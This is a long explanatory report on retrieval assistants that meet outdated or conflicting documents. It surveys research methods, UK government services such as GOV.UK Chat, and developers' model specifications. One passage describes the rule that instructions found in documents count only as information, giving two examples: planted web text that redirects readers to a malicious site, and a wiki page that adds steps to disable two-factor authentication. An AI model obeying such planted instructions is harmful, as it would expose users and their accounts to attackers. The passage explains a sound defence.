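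The system then handles each conflict according to its type. If the documents describe different periods, as the vitamin D guidelines do, it gives priority to the latest and mentions that the answer has changed. If they express different opinions, it presents each view with its source. If they contradict each other on a fact, it scores them on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the other documents. It gives the most weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most. In 200 factual conflicts, this method picked the source that people had marked as right 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when the model was asked to pick directly.

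On three sets of questions, ConflictRAG answered 66% to 71% correctly, compared with 47% to 53% for ordinary retrieval with the same model. A simpler method, a single prompt telling the model to identify, classify and resolve the conflicts, achieved most of that gain, with 61% to 65% correct. ConflictRAG's lead over this prompt shrinks to between 3.1 and 3.7 points after a correction for the grading model's possible preference for ConflictRAG's annotated answers.

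Sorting conflicts by type helped. When Wang and colleagues made the system treat every conflict as factual, its score on one set fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. GPT-4o had inserted the conflicts in that set, so they base their main conclusions on the other two sets, which they call naturally occurring, although one of these is the collection from Xie and colleagues, who had ChatGPT write the false passages.

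### What the comparison costs

Wang and colleagues measured the detector on 5,000 pairs, equivalent to 500 questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Delay | Model fees per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89.2% | 0.12 s | none |
| Classifier, then model for doubtful pairs | 90.8% | 0.85 s | $0.026 |
| Model reads every pair | 95.1% | 2.34 s | $0.068 |

The combined system costs 62% less than the full check but loses most of the full check's benefit. Sending the pairs the classifier is unsure about to the model adds only 1.6 points to the classifier's accuracy, probably because the classifier was confident in many of the remaining errors. The combined system misses about one conflict in seven.

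The saving may not be worth it for a small operator. At the Los Angeles colleges' volume of 5,000 to 7,000 interactions a month, the combined check would cost about $130 to $180 a month, and the full check about $340 to $480. But the cost rises quickly with the number of documents. Twenty documents make 190 pairs, which would bring the full check to about $1.29 per question.

### When the only document is out of date

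ConflictRAG also checks retrieved text against the model's memory, so it can detect a conflict even when the search returns only one relevant page and there is no other document to compare it with. The model answers the question once without documents and once with them, and another prompt compares the two answers. In a test on 100 samples, this check was 81% accurate in determining whether the model's memory and the documents conflicted. When the answers differ, the system uses the retrieved text.

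That default suits the lamp shop's own returns policy, provided the index is current. It fails in the case Ahmed and colleagues studied, where a model has the current medical advice in memory but receives one outdated guideline. The rule about preferring the latest document never applies because there is only one. The memory check may detect the disagreement, but the system still gives the outdated answer. As the formula given earlier shows, deferring to the text is sensible only where the documents are right more often than the model's memory.

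By the time the system detects a conflict, it has already generated both answers, so an operator could record each disagreement and send it to the document's owner with little extra work.

### Changing how the next word is chosen

An older approach intervenes while the model is writing. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced context-aware decoding, which reduces the influence of the model's memory. The software runs the model twice for each word, with and without the document, and compares the logits, or raw scores, for each possible next word. It then favours words that the document made more likely:

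adjusted score = (1 + *α*) × score with the document − *α* × score without it

The number *α* sets the strength of the correction. When it is zero, the model writes as it normally would. According to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), the suggested value for knowledge conflicts is 0.9, and running the model twice doubles the computation.

Suppose the lamp shop's page gives 30 days, the model learned 60 in training, and "30" and "60" are the only words it might write next. The scores are invented.

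| Next word | Score without the page | Score with the page | Adjusted score (*α* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 × 2.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 1.10 |
| "30" | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.0 = 2.85 |

The page has narrowed the gap, but the model would still choose "60" with 62% probability. The adjustment raises the probability of "30" from 38% to 85%.

Context-aware decoding was a reasonable remedy for models that ignored their documents, like those Longpre and colleagues tested in 2021. But if the page is old and the model's memory is current, the same arithmetic pushes the model towards the outdated number. Researchers were still developing the idea in 2026, in papers such as *Two Views, Two Strengths*. One variant, AdaCAD, adjusts the strength of the correction to the degree of conflict, but Pham Van and Tran showed that the size of a disagreement does not indicate which source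 is right.

### Training a model to weigh its sources

Three systems from 2026 try to make the model itself more selective. TCR, by Ye and colleagues, separates a passage's relevance from its reliability. They took 5,000 facts from Wikidata and paired each with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence. A small standard encoder, which converts text into vectors, put all three kinds of sentence in one overlapping cluster.

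TCR uses two trained encoders. One places both a paraphrase and a contradiction of a text near the original, because all three concern the same subject, while the other places only the paraphrase near it. A passage that scores high with the first encoder and low with the second is on the right subject but conflicts on the facts. A third score estimates whether the model can answer from memory. TCR feeds all three scores to the model as extra input.

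On a test of detecting conflicts, TCR scored 84.3 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for ordinary prompting. With a single web page per question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 54.8% correctly using TCR and 51.2% using Astute RAG. The paper is inconsistent about how well TCR resists misleading passages. According to the abstract, such passages overrode the model's knowledge 29.3 points less often with TCR. In the results, the rate labelled as measuring this rises from 19.5% to 61.9%, although lower is better. The label may be reversed, but the change of 42.4 points still wouldn't match the figure in the abstract.

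TCR's measure of factual agreement also has a problem, because it compares the passage with the user's question. "How long do I have to return a lamp?" contains no number, so the encoder has little basis for scoring a page with a 30-day limit above one with a 60-day limit.

Ye and colleagues also derive a rule from the model's behaviour: rely on the model's memory when the third score is above 0.7, and otherwise examine the document. The model switched to the document's answer only 4% of the time when the score was above 0.7, compared with about 42% when it was below 0.3. This rule risks the opposite failure to ConflictRAG's, because a model may be highly confident in a minimum wage that was correct for years and reject a page with the new one.

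*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that uses staged debates to train a small model. The small model answers a question with a passage attached, a stronger model criticises the answer, and a third model decides when to stop. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can label each question by whether the passage, the small model's memory or both supported that answer. Training then teaches the small model to favour correct answers over the wrong ones given in the debate. The debates happen only during training, so they don't slow the finished assistant.

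The table shows the share of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Passages supplied | Ordinary prompting | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Wrong | 11.3% | 37.5% |
| Contradicting each other | 59.5% | 90.6% |

TRACE improved both the model's use of correct passages and its resistance to wrong ones, whereas many of the measures described earlier improved one but worsened the other. The trained model still got most questions wrong when the passage was wrong. The untrained model had answered 32.3% of those questions correctly without any passage.

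Part of TRACE's improvement comes from training the model to finish its answers, which has little to do with choosing between sources. Some models stopped early and wrote "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom", which the test marks as wrong. Removing this part of the training cut the average score from 65.5% to 61.4%, while removing the debates cut it only to 62.8%. TRACE was weaker when useful passages were mixed with irrelevant ones, as they often are in real search results. On one such set, a Llama model trained with TRACE scored 31.2%, while another method reached 37.1%.

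*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how strongly the model's memory contributes to each word. Every layer of the model contains a feed-forward component, the part that researchers most associate with stored facts. SPARK multiplies that component's output by a number between 0 and 2, where values below 1 weaken memory and values above 1 strengthen it. The system learns when to do each by generating several answers to each training question and receiving a reward for those that match the reference answer. The rest of the model stays unchanged.

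SPARK raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 56.0 to 67.0, based on word overlap with the correct answers. An 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 75.1 to 75.9, so the benefit may be small for the much larger models that many operators use. Li, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested SPARK mostly on general-knowledge questions and not yet on noisier, real-world search results.

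Designers tested all these systems mainly on trivia and encyclopedia questions, with models of 13 billion parameters or fewer or, in ConflictRAG's case, older commercial models. The results may not carry over to questions about an institution's policies. Unlike the answers to most encyclopedia questions, those answers may depend on when a customer ordered or a student enrolled.

Zhou and colleagues studied a problem closer to an institution's, because they worked with official records that really change. Public databases list more than 200,000 software vulnerabilities found over the past decade, and maintainers have since revised over 30,000 of the entries. The researchers collected 1,260 entries before and after revision and trained a model to prefer the later version. Together with an improved search, this raised a correctness score from 0.49 to 0.76. The method suits records where the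 latest version always replaces the earlier one, but it would teach the lamp shop's assistant to ignore a 60-day rule that still covers some customers.

### Why documents disagree

Preferring the newest source is right for only some disagreements. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 search queries, each with about nine web results. Two annotators with linguistic training independently labeled whether and why each query's results disagreed, then settled their differences, and a third expert reviewed the labels. The researchers also defined what a good answer does in each case.

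| Relation between the sources | Example query | A good answer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | When did the Titanic set sail? | Gives the answer plainly, without inventing doubt | 161 |
| The question is ambiguous or has several right answers | What is the meaning of CI in police? | Combines the answers and explains when each applies | 115 |
| Opinions or research findings differ | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Describes the views neutrally | 115 |
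| Some sources are outdated | How many exoplanets have been discovered? | Gives the latest figure and may mention the older ones | 62 |
| A source is wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignores the unreliable source | 5 |

Later work has adopted these categories. For example, *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs a model to choose one of the five labels and then write an answer that fits it.

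A conflict between an institution's documents can fit more than one category. For a new customer, the lamp shop's 60-day page is outdated and the 30-day page applies. For a customer who hasn't given an order date, the question is ambiguous and both windows may be right. A good answer would give both, with the dates they cover, or ask when the customer ordered. Cattan and colleagues left out clarifying questions because they wanted one approach that worked for every type of conflict.

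### How well current models recognise the cause

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on 406 of these queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right category 70.0% of the time, up from 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7%.

They also tested 11 decision models, which choose from fixed options instead of writing text. These scored between 50.0% and 67.0% and cost at most $0.41 per thousand queries, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. As in ConflictRAG, the researchers then sent the queries each decision model was least confident about to the larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they sent a quarter of the queries, eight of the 11 combinations did about as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost.

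Even at full price, Gemini 3.8 Flash costs less than half a cent per query, about a seventh of the cost of ConflictRAG's combined check, largely because it reads all the results at once instead of pair by pair. The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they don't show which method detects more conflicts. But the price of checking is no longer much of an obstacle.

The models barely used dates. Removing every date from the search results, or adding each result's rank by age, did not significantly change any model's accuracy. Khatri and colleagues suggest that the models recognise outdated pages from their content, such as the word "former" or conflicting values. Many policy pages contain no such wording. For example, the sentence "You have 60 days to return your purchase" reads the same whether or not the rule still applies.

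A single false source among several that agree was also hard to detect. The researchers planted one in each of 96 sets of results. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these sets as containing misinformation, and wrongly gave the same label to 3.1% of the unaltered sets.

Khatri and colleagues tested whether recognising the category improves the answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers and used a model to judge whether each one behaved as Cattan and colleagues recommend. Without a label, 87.9% did, compared with 91.6% with a label predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 95.3% with the correct label. Correct labels helped more where sources were outdated, raising the share from 72.7% to 87.3%. When a second model judged the answers, correct labels still helped but predicted ones did not. Neither judging model was given the search results, so an answer that was judged well-behaved could still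 misreport its sources.

### Trials on real policy documents

In the trials closest to an institution's situation, the system checks policy documents for contradictions before anyone asks a question. If staff correct a contradiction then, the assistant doesn't have to notice it in every conversation. The difficulty is the number of comparisons. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system being tested at a US police department. The department's 84 or so policy documents split into 19,737 passages, and comparing every pair would take about 195 million comparisons.

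Policy Central avoids this in two ways. A quick scan of the whole library compares each passage only with those whose vectors are most similar, which left about 4,800 pairs for a model to judge. The scan took five minutes and cost $13. For a closer check, reviewers choose which documents to compare. A model lists the requirements in one document, a cheap model checks every section of the other against that list, and a stronger model examines possible problems. Checking one procedure against another that had 100 sections took 42 seconds and cost $0.41.

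Finding a contradiction proved harder than recognising one. The test set contained 26 conflicting pairs, such as one rule requiring two hours of annual refresher training and another requiring four. The closer check recognised 88.5% of the conflicts when given the right sections, but caught 61.5% when it had to find them in full documents. Baker and colleagues estimate that the quick scan catches about 42%. A search for similar text easily misses conflicts between differently worded rules. For example, a rule that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty conflicted with one requiring uniform on extra-duty jobs, but neither passage was among the other's 20 closest matches.

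Only about 40% of the conflicts the system flagged in testing were genuine, and the share will probably be lower in use, where conflicts are rarer. Models also assigned most of the test labels, and people checked only the disputed ones. The system can still save reviewers a lot of reading, but as Baker and colleagues warn, a report that flags no conflicts doesn't mean the library has none.

*CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system on the personnel policies of a local government and the University of South Florida. The local government's policies contain 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs. To find conflicts that a similarity search would miss, a model writes the opposite of each clause, and the software looks for real clauses that resemble it. For example, if a rule says employees may not schedule leave in their final two weeks, the model writes that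 they may.

A second model then reads each suspicious pair with five clauses of surrounding text on either side, because policies often state a general rule and put the exception in the next sentence. On the local government's policies, the surrounding text cut GPT-5.1's false alarms from 29 to 5, but it also reduced the number of planted contradictions the model found from 81 to 76 out of 100. Across the models tested, the system caught 82% to 94% of contradictions within a single document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents, the kind that arise when staff update one page and forget another.

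The system also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's rules and two in a US Defense Department personnel manual. For instance, one university policy requires staff to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form", while another names a different form for the same report. The researchers confirmed all five by reading the original documents, but they have no complete list of real contradictions, so they can't tell how many the system missed.

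Neither study measured whether fixing the contradictions improved an assistant's answers. The software also can't determine which of two conflicting rules should stand, a decision Baker and colleagues leave to the police department's policy and legal staff.

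## Who keeps the documents current: two British government services

After an organisation chooses between two conflicting rules, someone has to correct every document that contains the rejected one. Two British government services divide this work differently. The Department for Education (DfE) runs the AI Content Store, a library of official teaching documents for companies that build AI tools for schools. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers the public's questions using guidance written by other departments.

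### The AI Content Store

The store's interface, which lets developers' software request documents, has been available since 17 February 2026, according to *AIECS Public Serving API* (2026) from the Department for Education (DfE). The DfE's *Licensing* page lists five sources: the DfE itself; Ofsted, the schools inspectorate; the Standards and Testing Agency, which runs primary school tests; the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that reviews evidence on teaching; and Oak National Academy, which makes lesson materials. Developers can reuse most of the content under an open licence if they credit these bodies.

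Each body is responsible for what it publishes, and the interface lets developers filter files by publisher. But a publisher as large as Ofsted is too broad to serve as the document owner for a particular file. The DfE looks after the store as a whole. The government made it responsible for the store's "ongoing maintenance" in answers to companies entering a 2024 competition, published on Contracts Finder. Faculty, an AI company, holds a contract for the store, and the government increased the contract's value in January 2026, according to a notice on Find a Tender.

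The store divides documents into passages of about 500 tokens. A developer can request a log of the files that changed between two dates, and the published examples show how to filter by tags such as "version:v1". Few of the operators in the earlier sections had anything as useful. But developers have to check the log themselves, as the interface has no listed function for alerting them to a change. If a company copied the curriculum in March and never checked the log, its tool would keep using the March text.

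Under the trial's *Terms of Service*, a copy of which is on the store's test site, the Department for Education (DfE) may change the data's structure "without extensive notice" and may withdraw the service at any time. It will announce a closure on the site and by email "where possible". It advises developers not to rely on the store for "mission-critical applications" and forbids them to imply that it has endorsed their products. The terms contain no commitment on how soon the store will reflect a change to an official document.

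These are reasonable terms for a trial, but they leave the company that sells a tool responsible for keeping it up to date. The Department for Education is also giving extra technical help to five organisations from June to December 2026. Its *Advanced Support Programme* excludes AI tutors and chatbots that talk to pupils, so a teacher is more likely to see an outdated answer before a pupil does.

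### Where the 92% figure comes from

The government announced the store in August 2024. According to the UK government's *Teachers to get more trustworthy AI tech*, tests had shown that "this kind of data" could raise a model's accuracy to 92%, from 67% with "no targeted data". The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Teachers to use AI for marking and lesson planning* went further and presented the 67% as the accuracy of current commercial tools.

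Both numbers come from *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024), a technical report that Faculty wrote for the UK's Department for Education (DfE). Faculty built a trial tool that finds spelling, punctuation and grammar mistakes in the writing of Year 4 pupils, who are eight or nine years old. The test had 47 sentences, each with one deliberate mistake. The tool succeeded on a sentence only if it marked the right place and matched the mistake to the right requirement in the national curriculum.

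| Stage of development | Mistakes correctly identified | Accuracy in Faculty's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grammar checker | 12 of 47 | 33% |
| GPT models also look for mistakes | 30 of 47 | 67% |
| Better rules for matching mistakes to the curriculum | 38 of 47 | 85% |
| Fuller curriculum definitions and better location of mistakes | 43 of 47 | 92% |

The counts give slightly lower percentages than the summary for every stage (30 of 47 is 64%, for example). The larger problem is that the government describes 67% as the score of a model without targeted data, when the tool was already matching mistakes to a coded version of the curriculum. Most of the later gain came from better matching rules. Fuller definitions and examples contributed to the last five sentences, but Faculty made other changes at the same time and didn't measure each change's effect separately.

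The choice of model mattered at least as much. On the same sentences, replacing GPT-4 with the cheaper GPT-3.5 cut accuracy from 92% to 63%.

The 92% also overstates the tool's performance, because Faculty used these sentences to improve the tool during development, and GPT had written them from the same coded requirements that the tool used. In a more realistic test, the final version missed 41% of the mistakes inserted into 11 pupils' essays.

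Faculty's report contains better evidence for preparing official text, but no accuracy figure. When the team gave GPT the full curriculum, it often couldn't match a mistake to a requirement, and the matches it made were almost always wrong or inconsistent. Retrieval also worked badly because it tended to find curriculum passages related to the essay's subject instead of the pupil's mistakes. The coded version solved both problems and cut processing costs by roughly 85%. None of these tests measured what happens when the curriculum changes.

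The DfE has since tested the store itself. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Pupils* (2026), the minister Baroness Smith of Malvern promised a full report on the pilot before the end of the academic year. Results from working products would be a better basis for judging the store than the 92% figure.

### When the curriculum changes

England's national curriculum is due for a major revision. In its November 2025 response to an independent review of curriculum and assessment, the government said it planned to publish the new version by spring 2027 and have schools start teaching it in September 2028. For more than a year, teachers will need the old curriculum for their current lessons and the new one to prepare for 2028.

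The document store therefore shouldn't delete the old text when the new one appears. A version tag alone won't be enough, because a tool also needs information about which school years each version covers and which year the teacher is asking about. The lamp shop had the same problem when its 60-day rule still applied to some customers.

Updating the store won't update the tools either. Each company has to notice the change, download the new files, rebuild its index and check anything it derived from the old text. In Faculty's trial tool, programmers had copied each requirement into the code with a description, examples and the year pupils should learn it. Under one entry, Year 4 pupils should put a comma after an opening phrase such as "In the morning". If the new curriculum moved that requirement to Year 5, the tool would keep marking Year 4 pupils against it until somebody edited the entry.

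If a coded entry differs from the curriculum, the curriculum should prevail, because it sets the rule that the entry only reports. A teacher may have no easy way to notice the difference. The credit line that the licence requires names the five bodies but not the version or date of their texts. Companies could add the curriculum version to that line with almost no effort.

### How GOV.UK Chat chooses and checks its sources

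GDS built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and released the assistant in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, and those who signed in could choose to use the assistant, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. GDS planned to start testing ways to add GOV.UK Chat to the website later that year.

The assistant answers only from guidance published on GOV.UK, which totals 80,000 pages according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). It uses retrieval because the pages change often. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *GOV.UK Chat* reports that retrieval gave more accurate answers than training a model further on the text.

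The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how GOV.UK Chat selects its sources. Before a search, software uses information about each page to favour authoritative, up-to-date text. It splits pages into sections and keeps their headings, so a passage about one group of people is less likely to lose the heading that identifies them. After the search, it reorders the results by document type, using weights that GDS chose with its content specialists.

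Weighting documents by type is sensible. The press release about the 92%, for example, is still on GOV.UK and accurately records what ministers announced in 2024, but it's a poor source on the store today. Weighting can't solve the harder case of two guidance pages that disagree, because both are the same type.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) judges GOV.UK Chat on six criteria: faithfulness to the retrieved text, relevance to the question, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and the risk of inappropriate content. Specialists and automated tools grade the answers. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. The two public pilots behind the article involved more than 10,000 people and about 26,500 questions.

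The standard is strict in that an answer covering only part of a question can count as inaccurate. The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS doesn't specify which questions the 90% accuracy figure covers. If it covers only those the assistant answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

A more important limitation is that GDS checks facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeats an outdated page can pass, as it could in New York's reviews. Users have the same difficulty when they check answers themselves. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes a "check this answer" feature that links to the pages behind each reply. This helps users catch a reply that misstates a page, but not one that accurately repeats a page's error.

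### Old pages that nobody owns

Reports on the pilots by the Government Digital Service (GDS) don't include a count of wrong answers caused by old or overlapping guidance, but they make clear that departments have to fix such pages. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), GDS tells departments that the assistant "can only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK".

One answer may depend on several departments. In an example from GDS, a new parent asks what help is available, and the answer requires information from the tax authority, the benefits department and the DfE. If each department's page has a 95% chance of being current, and the chances are independent, there is an 86% chance that all three are current. The parent sees a single answer and can't tell which department to contact about a mistake.

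*How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (2026) describes how the Department for Business and Trade searched GOV.UK for pages that were supposed to give up-to-date information but had no owner, had not been updated for five years and had fewer than 11 views in that time. Some came from a predecessor department, and nobody had transferred them when the government reorganised its ministries.

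A page with ten views in five years does little harm while people have to find it themselves. But an assistant that searches by similarity doesn't take page views into account, so it could give the page's contents to anyone who asks the right question. The department's search for such pages is a good start because deleting them carries little risk, but it won't find an outdated page that people still read or one whose owner ignores it.

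Andrea Leary, who works at the same department, argues in *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness* (2025) that AI tools are not the main risk. Leary describes them as another channel for the department's information and recommends improving the content, which the department controls. That is good advice for outdated pages, and it also helps people who use other chatbots, which GDS doesn't control. The assistant still needs to be checked, because a model can misread a correct page.

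### A page that warns its readers

Some government documentation warns readers when a review is overdue. The front page of the Department for Education's *Explore education statistics API documentation*, a guide for programmers, shows that it was last reviewed on 18 September 2024 and was due for another review a year later. No review was recorded by that date, and the page now carries a warning that this "might mean the content is out of date".

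The warning is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. Its caution is also appropriate, because a missed review means only that nobody has confirmed the page, and the content may still be right. A review date is therefore weaker evidence that a page is out of date than a stated end date is. Large models used stated end dates well in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues.

The page also shows that a document can have a named owner without anyone being responsible for it. Its owner is "#alerts", which looks like a chat channel. A channel can remain in place when employees leave, but nobody will review the page unless somebody in the channel accepts the job. The warning is shown to readers, who can't fix the page, and would be more useful if it also went to a manager.

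The documentation seems to have moved, too. The current site includes the Department for Education's *Get a data set version's changes*, which explains how to list the changes between one version of a data set and the next. An earlier copy remains on the old site and gives a different address for the service. An assistant that indexed both sites would have two nearly identical pages and could send a programmer to the wrong address. Whoever moves a page should replace the old copy with a link to the new one.

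### Who does each task

The table shows how the two services divide the work of keeping documents current.

| Task | AI Content Store | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an owner | The publishing body, with no public list of owners for individual files | The department that publishes the page |
| Setting a review date | The publishing body | The publishing department |
| Recording what replaces what | The DfE, through the change log and version tags | GOV.UK's database, for versions of the same page |
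| Removing old copies | The DfE in the store, each company in its own tool | The publishing department |
| Refreshing the index | The DfE for the store, each company for its tool | GDS |
| Sending errors to the owner | Users email the store's team, which has to pass errors on | GDS reviews conversations and has to contact the department |

GOV.UK handles successive versions of a page well. *Use the GOV.UK publishing database* explains that one database keeps every published version and another holds only the latest. (The second is called the Content Store, but is unrelated to the DfE system of the same name.) This preserves a record of what a page contained on a given date without leaving old versions among the live ones. It doesn't help if a department publishes a new rule on a new page and forgets the old page, because the second database will hold the latest version of both.

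The last row of the table is the weakest part of both arrangements. GDS has specialists from other departments assess answers, but its published accounts don't describe a routine way to send a faulty page back to its owner or confirm that somebody has corrected it. GDS also rules out fixes for single questions, because improvements have to work across the whole site. That is sensible for the software and avoids the many fixed replies that some colleges have to maintain. But it means the only proper remedy for a wrong page is to correct it, so reports of errors have to reach someone who can do that.

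A useful error report would include the question, the answer, the passage the model received and the date of the indexed copy. The page's owner could then tell whether the page is wrong, the index is out of date or the model misread the text. If the page is wrong, the owner should correct it, and the team running the assistant should refresh the index and ask the question again.

### Central and distributed ownership

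The best argument for leaving pages with departments is that they know when their own rules change. If checking a page took ten minutes, a central team of about eight people could check all 80,000 pages once a year, in roughly 13,300 hours. But the team wouldn't know whether an import rule or a benefit rate had changed unless the responsible department told them.

Distributed ownership fails when everyone assumes that someone else is checking the documents. PCSS, a computing centre in Poznań, Poland, has an assistant that draws on about 2,000 documents from around 30 contributors. Users treat the assistant as the single source of truth, while the contributors expect it to take care of data quality, so the documents may go unchecked.

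The average contributor at PCSS has about 67 documents. Reviewing them once a year, at ten minutes each, would take about 11 hours, so lack of time doesn't justify skipping the review. The contributors' expectation of the AI is also unrealistic, because the systems in the previous section missed so many contradictions. PCSS could correct that expectation by requiring contributors to confirm each document before it enters the index and again on its review date.

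A central team is better placed to do work that crosses departmental boundaries, such as finding pages without owners, comparing guidance from different departments and noticing when an owner misses a review. It can also make sure that a reorganisation doesn't leave pages behind, as happened with the pages the Department for Business and Trade found. It makes sense for departments to decide what a page should contain and for the central team to check that they have done so.

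The central team also needs some power over pages whose owners don't respond. For low-risk subjects, it could rank overdue pages lower and show the date of their last review. For benefits, tax or immigration, where a wrong answer can make someone lose money or the right to stay in the country, it should stop the assistant from using an overdue page and send users to the department until the owner confirms the text. Removing every overdue page from the index would be too harsh, because many will still be correct and the assistant would lose answers that people need.

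## What developers tell models to do when a document seems wrong

When an assistant answers from an outdated page that no one has corrected yet, its reply depends partly on the operator's instructions and partly on how the developer trained the model to treat those instructions. OpenAI describes the behaviour it is aiming for in the Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic does so in a constitution for its Claude models.

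Under both documents, operators have broad control over an assistant, and the model should be honest about uncertainty. Neither appears to contain a specific rule for a policy page that was right when written but is now wrong.

### Authority in the Model Spec

OpenAI ranks instructions in five levels, by where they come from. "Root" rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next are OpenAI's settings for particular products, then instructions from the developer (OpenAI's word for what this report calls the operator), then instructions from the user. Last are guidelines, which the model can set aside if the context calls for it. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares the August and October 2026 versions and finds all five levels still in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the ranking "fundamentally unchanged".

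Reference documents usually fall outside this ranking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives quoted text, attached files and the output of tools such as search "no authority by default", and requires the model to treat any instructions in them as information. This mainly defends against attackers, who might plant text on a web page telling models to send readers to a malicious site.

Authority here means the power to direct the model, not accuracy. The sentence "You have 30 days to return your purchase" isn't an instruction to the model, so the rule doesn't settle whether the model should believe it. Operators usually settle that with an instruction such as "answer questions about returns from these pages". OpenAI allows them to delegate authority to a document in this way, whether staff attached it or a search tool found it.

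The 2025 version also tells the model to consider an instruction's purpose as well as its wording. An employer who tells an assistant to answer from the staff handbook presumably wants staff to get correct information about their pay. On that reading, the instruction doesn't require the model to hide a likely error. But another employer might have written the same instruction to stop the model from adding anything of its own, and the model can't always tell which the employer intended.

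One of OpenAI's examples comes close to this problem. A user asks the assistant to carry out security updates listed on a company wiki, and the page includes steps to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The model should question those steps and ask the user to confirm them. That works for an employee who can check with the IT department, but a customer who asks a shop's assistant about returns can't confirm the policy. An outdated wage is also harder to notice than the wiki's suspicious steps because it looks normal.

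The 2025 rule on superseded instructions doesn't help a model choose between conflicting documents either. Under the rule, a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level of authority, so the outcome depends on the order of messages. But two versions of a returns page can arrive together in one set of search results, and neither has any authority of its own.

The October 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec added a section, "Consider context carefully", on using past conversations, files and tool results. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) says the model should weigh how useful this material is against the risks, including that it may be out of date. If something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details have changed.

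OpenAI therefore recognises outdated information as a risk. But the examples that Cornelißen and 日本時事新聞 describe mostly concern the user's own history and preferences, and none involves an operator's outdated policy. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases.

The update's broader principles are more useful. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in "situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and that minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences. Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that a model should point out information a person may have overlooked rather than substitute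 its own judgment for theirs, and OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions. The passage concerns people's wishes, not facts, but it suggests that a model should mention a possibly wrong number in a handbook rather than quietly replace it.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on judgment than on ranked rules. Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, names Anthropic, operators and users as the three "principals" whose interests and instructions Claude has to balance. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines, such as on connecting Claude to tools. Claude should put these ahead of general helpfulness, but they must never conflict with the constitution.

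The constitution compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an operator's unusual restriction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even an unstated one. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, so Claude should treat instructions in them as information. As in the Model Spec, this rule doesn't specify how much to believe a document's contents.

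Anthropic also wants Claude to express as much confidence as the evidence supports, and to volunteer relevant information unless there is a good reason not to, which can include an operator's business reasons. Operators may limit what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should always tell people what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

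These principles would let a shop instruct Claude to follow the shop's own returns policy. They make it harder to justify an instruction to quote employees a figure for the legal minimum wage that Claude has good reason to think is too low. But the constitution doesn't specify how strong that reason has to be, or whether Claude should warn the employee, the employer or both.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is to have the model answer only from the documents, as the Government Digital Service does with GOV.UK Chat. The great advantage is control, because testers can compare each answer with an approved text, and correcting the page also corrects the answers. Operators also have a strong claim to decide what their assistants tell people, because they may have to pay for the mistakes, as Air Canada did.

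The objection to telling a model to follow the document is that the assistant will repeat an outdated page even when the model has the right answer. Such instructions had this effect in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. The remedy is to fix the page, as supporters can reply, but somebody has to notice the error first. A model that has learned a newer rule may be the first to detect the error, and this policy stops it from saying so.

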